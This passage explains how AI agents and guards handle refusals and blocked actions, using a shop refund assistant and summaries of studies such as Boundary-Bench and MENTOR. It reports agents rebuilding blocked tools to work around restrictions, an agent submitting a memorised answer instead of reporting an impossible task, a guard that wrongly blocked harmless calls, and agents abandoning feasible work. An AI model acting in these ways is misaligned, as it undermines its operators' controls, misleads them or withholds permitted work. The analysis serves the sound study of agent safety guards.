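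The developer also has to decide whether a blocked attempt counts as a violation. Banerjee and colleagues count any call to a forbidden tool, even if the tool rejected it. This measures the model's judgment well but overstates the harm. The shop should log attempts and completed violations separately, because a reliable cap on refunds would eliminate completed violations without changing the number of attempts.

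### When the refusal option pays for itself

Suppose the shop also tests a version of its assistant with no refusal option, and this version gets 760 of the 1,000 requests right. It completes 40 more of the solvable requests than the version that can refuse, but it gives a wrong or substitute answer to all 200 unsolvable ones. Which version is better depends on how much harm a wrong action does.

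Let a right answer be worth 1 and a wrong action cost $h$. A correct refusal costs nothing. A needless refusal or an error costs 0.2 for the customer's trouble, in addition to the lost benefit of a right answer. The version that can refuse gave 720 right answers and 70 wrong ones, refused 30 solvable requests and had 30 errors, so its total value is

$$720 - 0.2 \times (30 + 30) - 70h = 708 - 70h.$$

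The version without a refusal option is worth $760 - 240h$. The refusal option is therefore better when

$$708 - 70h > 760 - 240h, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad h > \frac{52}{170} \approx 0.31.$$

If each wrong action subtracts 0.1 from the score, the version that always answers scores 736 and the version that can refuse scores 701. If each wrong action subtracts 1, the scores are 520 and 638. For the shop, a payment that nobody asked for probably warrants a penalty far above the break-even value of 0.31, while a link to the wrong help page may warrant one below it. The developer can use this calculation to decide whether to offer refusal at all, while the assistant uses the earlier threshold to decide whether to answer a single request.

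The result depends heavily on how common unsolvable requests are. Test sets contain many of them so that the developer can measure refusals accurately, but they may be rare among real customers. With the assistant's success and refusal rates unchanged, having the option loses 0.06 on each solvable request, because there are 5% fewer right answers and 5% more needless refusals and errors. On each unsolvable request it gains $0.85h - 0.02$. If only 20 requests in 1,000 are unsolvable, the break-even point is

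$$h = \frac{0.06 \times 980 + 0.02 \times 20}{0.85 \times 20} \approx 3.5,$$

more than ten times as high as in the test set. The shop should therefore measure the rates on its test set and then weight them by the mix of requests in its own logs.

If the developer turned half of the 30 false refusals into right answers, the break-even point would fall from 0.31 to 0.20. If every correct refusal went to a member of staff, at a cost of 0.3 each, it would rise to 0.57. A shop can reduce false refusals with better prompts or rules, and can reduce staff referrals by refusing outright when no manager can approve the request.

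### Agents that keep working when blocked

The worked example assumes that the assistant either refuses or answers. An AI agent can instead keep trying after a rule stops it, which costs money even if it never does anything forbidden. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this with a test called Boundary-Bench. They ran twelve coding agents, each a model paired with the software that lets it run commands, on 89 tasks from a public test called Terminal-Bench. Each agent attempted every task three times under each of three policy levels:

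- In the open setting, the agent had administrator rights, full internet access and a writable file system.
- The middle level took away administrator rights.
- The strictest level also limited the agent to a fixed list of 205 internet domains and made most of the file system read-only.

These policies act on the environment, not the decoder. The agent can write any command, but a forbidden one fails with an ordinary error, such as a web server's 403 code or a notice that a file system is read-only. The researchers didn't tell the agents about the policy, so the agents had to work out from the errors what was forbidden.

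A strict policy can make a task impossible, and an agent shouldn't lose marks for that. The researchers therefore checked whether each task could still be completed under the strictest level. They first ran each task's reference solution, and 50 still worked. For another 32 tasks, they wrote a new solution that obeyed the policy, for example by installing a program in the agent's own folder. They examined the remaining seven one by one and found that the instructions themselves required something forbidden. Six required writing to a read-only part of the system, and the seventh required a file available only from a blocked website.

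The audit also found five scoring programs that were too narrow. One task asked for a working copy of the database program SQLite. Agents built it in their own folders, but the scoring program checked only the usual system location, so every run under the strictest policy failed. When the scoring program also accepted the agent's folder, 80.6% of the runs passed.

The strictest policy appeared to lower the agents' success rates by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points across all 89 tasks. Leaving out the seven impossible tasks reduces that drop to between 2.4 and 13.5 points. The table shows the outcomes of all runs on the 82 solvable tasks.

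| Policy level | Success | Early stop | Wrong solution | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 72.5% | 2.4% | 12.8% | 12.0% |
| No administrator rights | 66.9% | 2.6% | 15.5% | 14.5% |
| Strictest | 65.1% | 2.7% | 15.5% | 16.4% |

Success fell by 7.4 points, but early stops rose by only 0.3. Agents that hit a restriction mostly kept going, and nearly all the extra failures were runs that used up their time or ended with a wrong solution.

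However, early stops are only a rough stand-in for refusals. The study counts a failed run as an early stop if it was among the shortest tenth of runs on that task, whatever the agent wrote at the end. An agent that worked for half an hour and then correctly reported that it was stuck would count as having produced a wrong solution.

Persistence was reasonable on these 82 tasks, because a permitted solution existed and agents often found one, but it was expensive. Davidovich and colleagues ran one agent, based on GPT-5.6 Luna, 100 times on each of two tasks in the open setting and again under the strictest policy. The median cost of a run roughly tripled on both tasks. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Almost all the extra spending went on workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from its source code, and failed runs cost about as much as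 successful ones.

Under the restrictions, Grok 4.5's success rate over all 89 tasks fell the least (7.1 points), but its cost rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most (18.3 points), and its cost rose by 21.4%. Cost per run can also be misleading because it doesn't account for how many tasks were solved. Under the strictest policy, running GPT-5.6 Luna on the full set of tasks cost $15.41 with OpenAI's agent software and $10.26 with xAI's. But it solved 53.9% of the tasks with OpenAI's software and 25.5% with xAI's, so each solved task cost about $0.32 with OpenAI's and $0.45 with xAI's.

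Some of the waste may come from the form of the error. Runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 blocked attempts, and an estimated 62% of all blocked network attempts went to a site that had already been blocked in the same run. There were no repeat attempts after errors that looked final, such as one for a read-only file system. Part of the difference arises because programs that install software often retry a failed download without the agent's involvement. Still, the difference suggests that a permanent refusal should return an error code that no program will treat as a temporary fault.

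The seven impossible tasks would have been a good test of correct refusal if Boundary-Bench gave credit for stopping or for explaining the obstacle. In one of them, the agent had to count the tokens in a dataset it couldn't download. In 13 runs, it submitted the right number instead of stopping, probably because the model had seen the number in training, and the scoring program accepted it. If the dataset had changed since then, the agent would have confidently submitted a wrong number.

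The explicit refusals the agents met came from the model providers, whose safety classifiers interrupted 98 runs, mostly on security-themed tasks, and ended 73 of them. There were 28 interruptions in the open setting, 41 at the middle level and 29 at the strictest, so they didn't become steadily more common as the policy tightened. Counting them as the agents' response to the policy would be a mistake.

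### Blocking with advice

An agent wastes less effort if the system that blocks it also names a permitted next step. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that finds such steps by working out in advance where each tool call can lead. The guard starts from a manual written for people. In the paper's running example, an employee must check the distance before booking a trip, may not fly less than 500 kilometres, and may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available.

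Claude Opus 5 translates the manual into linear temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. Two of the travel rules become, in simplified form,

$$\neg\,\text{book} \ \mathbf{W} \ \text{check}, \qquad \mathbf{F}\,(\text{train booked} \lor \text{flight booked}).$$

The first rule forbids any booking until the agent has checked the distance. The second requires a successful booking before the agent finishes. A solver handles rules about the details of a call, such as the class of travel.

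A program then turns the rules into a game between the agent and its environment, played on a graph. At some positions the agent chooses a tool call, and at others the environment determines the result. Each position records which requirements the agent still has to meet. A call that breaks a rule leads to a sink, a position from which the agent can no longer comply. A sink corresponds to a dead end in token generation. The agent wins if it finishes having met every requirement.

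MENTOR analyses the graph before any customer arrives, so it can label the calls at every position. It marks a call as unsafe if the call leads immediately to the sink or makes a later violation unavoidable, and as progressing if the call helps to meet an outstanding requirement. For example, before the distance check, it marks both kinds of booking as unsafe and the check as progressing.

MENTOR can pass this information to the agent in two ways. The prompt shield waits for a complete call and, if the call is unsafe, blocks it and returns the relevant rule with a call that would be allowed. The token shield changes the model's probabilities while it writes the call. If $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$, the new value before renormalisation is

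$$\tilde p(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } v \text{ can lead only to unsafe calls,} \\ p(v) + \eta\, b_v & \text{if } v \text{ continues a progressing call,} \\ p(v) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the strength of the boost (0.5 in the experiments), and $b_v$ starts at 1 and rises at each step where the agent doesn't make the progressing call. The method adds this boost to an ordinary token mask to push the agent towards finishing the task.

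Suppose each tool name is one token and the agent has already checked the distance. The model gives another distance check a probability of 0.7, booking the flight 0.2 and finishing 0.1. The mask removes finishing because the agent hasn't booked the flight yet. With the mask alone, renormalisation would give the repeated check 78% and the booking 22%. The boost raises the booking from 0.2 to 0.7 before renormalisation, so each gets 50%. If the agent checks the distance again, $b_v$ rises to 2 and the booking's share becomes 63%.

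The token shield treats each argument of a call separately, so it can allow a forbidden combination of individually acceptable arguments. MENTOR therefore also checks every finished call.

Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with three existing guards on four small or medium-sized open models and four sets of tasks. A run succeeded if the agent completed the task and followed the manual. The table gives the average over all 16 combinations of model and task set.

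| Guard | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| DynaGuard, in which a language model judges each call | 36% |
| Progent, which checks calls mainly by their arguments | 46% |
| AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules to the whole history | 51% |
| MENTOR, prompt shield | 65% |
| MENTOR, token shield | 63% |

Agents did worse with DynaGuard than with no guard. In one run it blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless look-ups, because it incorrectly classified them as requiring the user's confirmation first. The agent cycled through the same three calls until it reached the limit.

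The comparison with AgentSpec is more informative because its rules came from the same translation process. One task asked for a business-class flight that the manual didn't allow, so the agent was supposed to book economy. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest an alternative, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight. MENTOR returned the same call with the class changed to economy. MENTOR also differs from AgentSpec in other ways, such as not letting the agent finish while a requirement is outstanding, so its advice may not account for the whole gap.

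A suggestion helps only if the model follows it. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the four models, sometimes repeated a blocked call despite a suggestion, and the token shield helped it more in those cases. But the token shield can add many calls. On the airline tasks, Qwen3 8B proposed 3.1 calls per task without a guard, 4.2 with the prompt shield and 14.2 with the token shield.

The prompt shield also made two commercial models more consistent. The share of airline tasks completed in all five attempts rose from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 55% to 64% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On another set, however, the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 mini completed at least once in five attempts fell from 95% to 86%. A mistranslated rule could cause such a drop by creating a false dead end that blocks the right call every time.

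MENTOR's design has two consequences for refusal. The first is that an agent under a duty to book a trip can't finish without booking one, even if every seat is sold. In the tests, the guard gave up insisting only after a fixed number of calls. Anand and colleagues note that if the manual allows an exception, the rule has to include it. For the shop, the duty should be to refund or refuse:

$$\mathbf{F}\,(\text{refunded} \lor \text{refused}).$$

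With only the first half, the token shield would block the assistant from ending the conversation and push it towards a payment.

Second, the advice to change business class to economy was right in the travel test because the manual prescribed that change. But changing a 400-dollar refund to 50 dollars would be a substitute answer, so the shop's guard should suggest asking the customer or passing the case to a manager.

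### When safety and completion conflict

Blocking a forbidden action can improve both safety and completion if the action would have spoiled the task. *Reason Less, Verify More* measured this with gates, simple programs that check an airline assistant's proposed booking changes and reject forbidden ones with a reason. With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs produced almost the same gain. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this result comes from a single set of runs and the true gain could be close to zero. The gates made little difference in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own rules.

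Nearly all the gain came from one gate, which stopped the assistant from cancelling ineligible bookings. It fired 161 times, and every block was correct. Only 5% of another gate's blocks were correct. Developers should count correct and incorrect blocks separately for each gate, because a good average can hide a gate that mostly blocks legitimate work.

A guard can also prevent violations without changing the completion rate much. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses rules whose enforcement a computer has proved correct, and its refusals identify the requirement that the agent failed to meet. On a standard test of customer-service agents, the guard blocked every call that the rules forbid, and with this feedback the success rate did not change significantly. The proof covers only the enforcement, so if a person or model mistranslates the written policy, the guard will enforce the wrong rule.

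Agents complete fewer tasks when they can't recover from a blocked action. Sah and colleagues had a language model check each action proposed by two small open models and send rejected actions back for revision. The checker intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of conversations, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended in safe success. After a block, the agents succeeded in at best 21% of cases, and almost never in the harder shop tasks. Checking also multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8. A well-built system would probably do better, because these models were weak and the checker let an action through after three rejected attempts.

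That last choice gives up the safety guarantee to keep the conversation going. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a better way to limit retries. Its guard can also send the agent corrective feedback, but once the agent runs out of attempts, the guard permanently blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all the feedback. This takes some staff time, but the shop never issues a forbidden refund.

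Agents can also give up too easily. *AgentGuard* (2026) added learned safety rules to a coding agent and had three reviewers judge 300 runs. The reviewers found that the rules made the agent safer in 129 runs and had an adverse effect in 32. In 55 runs the agent still failed to do some of the harmless work, and the study identifies the main remaining problem as agents abandoning feasible work after a block. The agents in Boundary-Bench, which saw only ordinary errors, tended to do the opposite. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but an explicit block may well make an agent more likely to stop, whether or not it should. This is another reason why a refusal should state what is still allowed.

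How an agent handles a rejection can matter more than the rejection itself. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, a customer with 180 dollars in an account asked to transfer 1,000. The payment tool rejected the transfer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro told the customer that the account didn't have enough money. The customer said the amount should have been 50, and Gemini made the transfer. In another example, Grok 4.6 only had to report an order's status. It tried to log in 18 times with a PIN that the simulated customer had made up, and every attempt failed. During this time it looked up the order and learned that it had been delivered, but it kept asking for the PIN until time ran out.

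Better guidance can prevent the second kind of failure, because a permitted way to finish existed, but it can't prevent the failure on the 400-dollar refund. If the customer won't accept less and no manager can approve the full amount, the shop has to either refuse the refund or break the rule. The assistant can still save money by refusing on the first attempt, and the shop can use the number of such refusals to decide whether the cap is too low.
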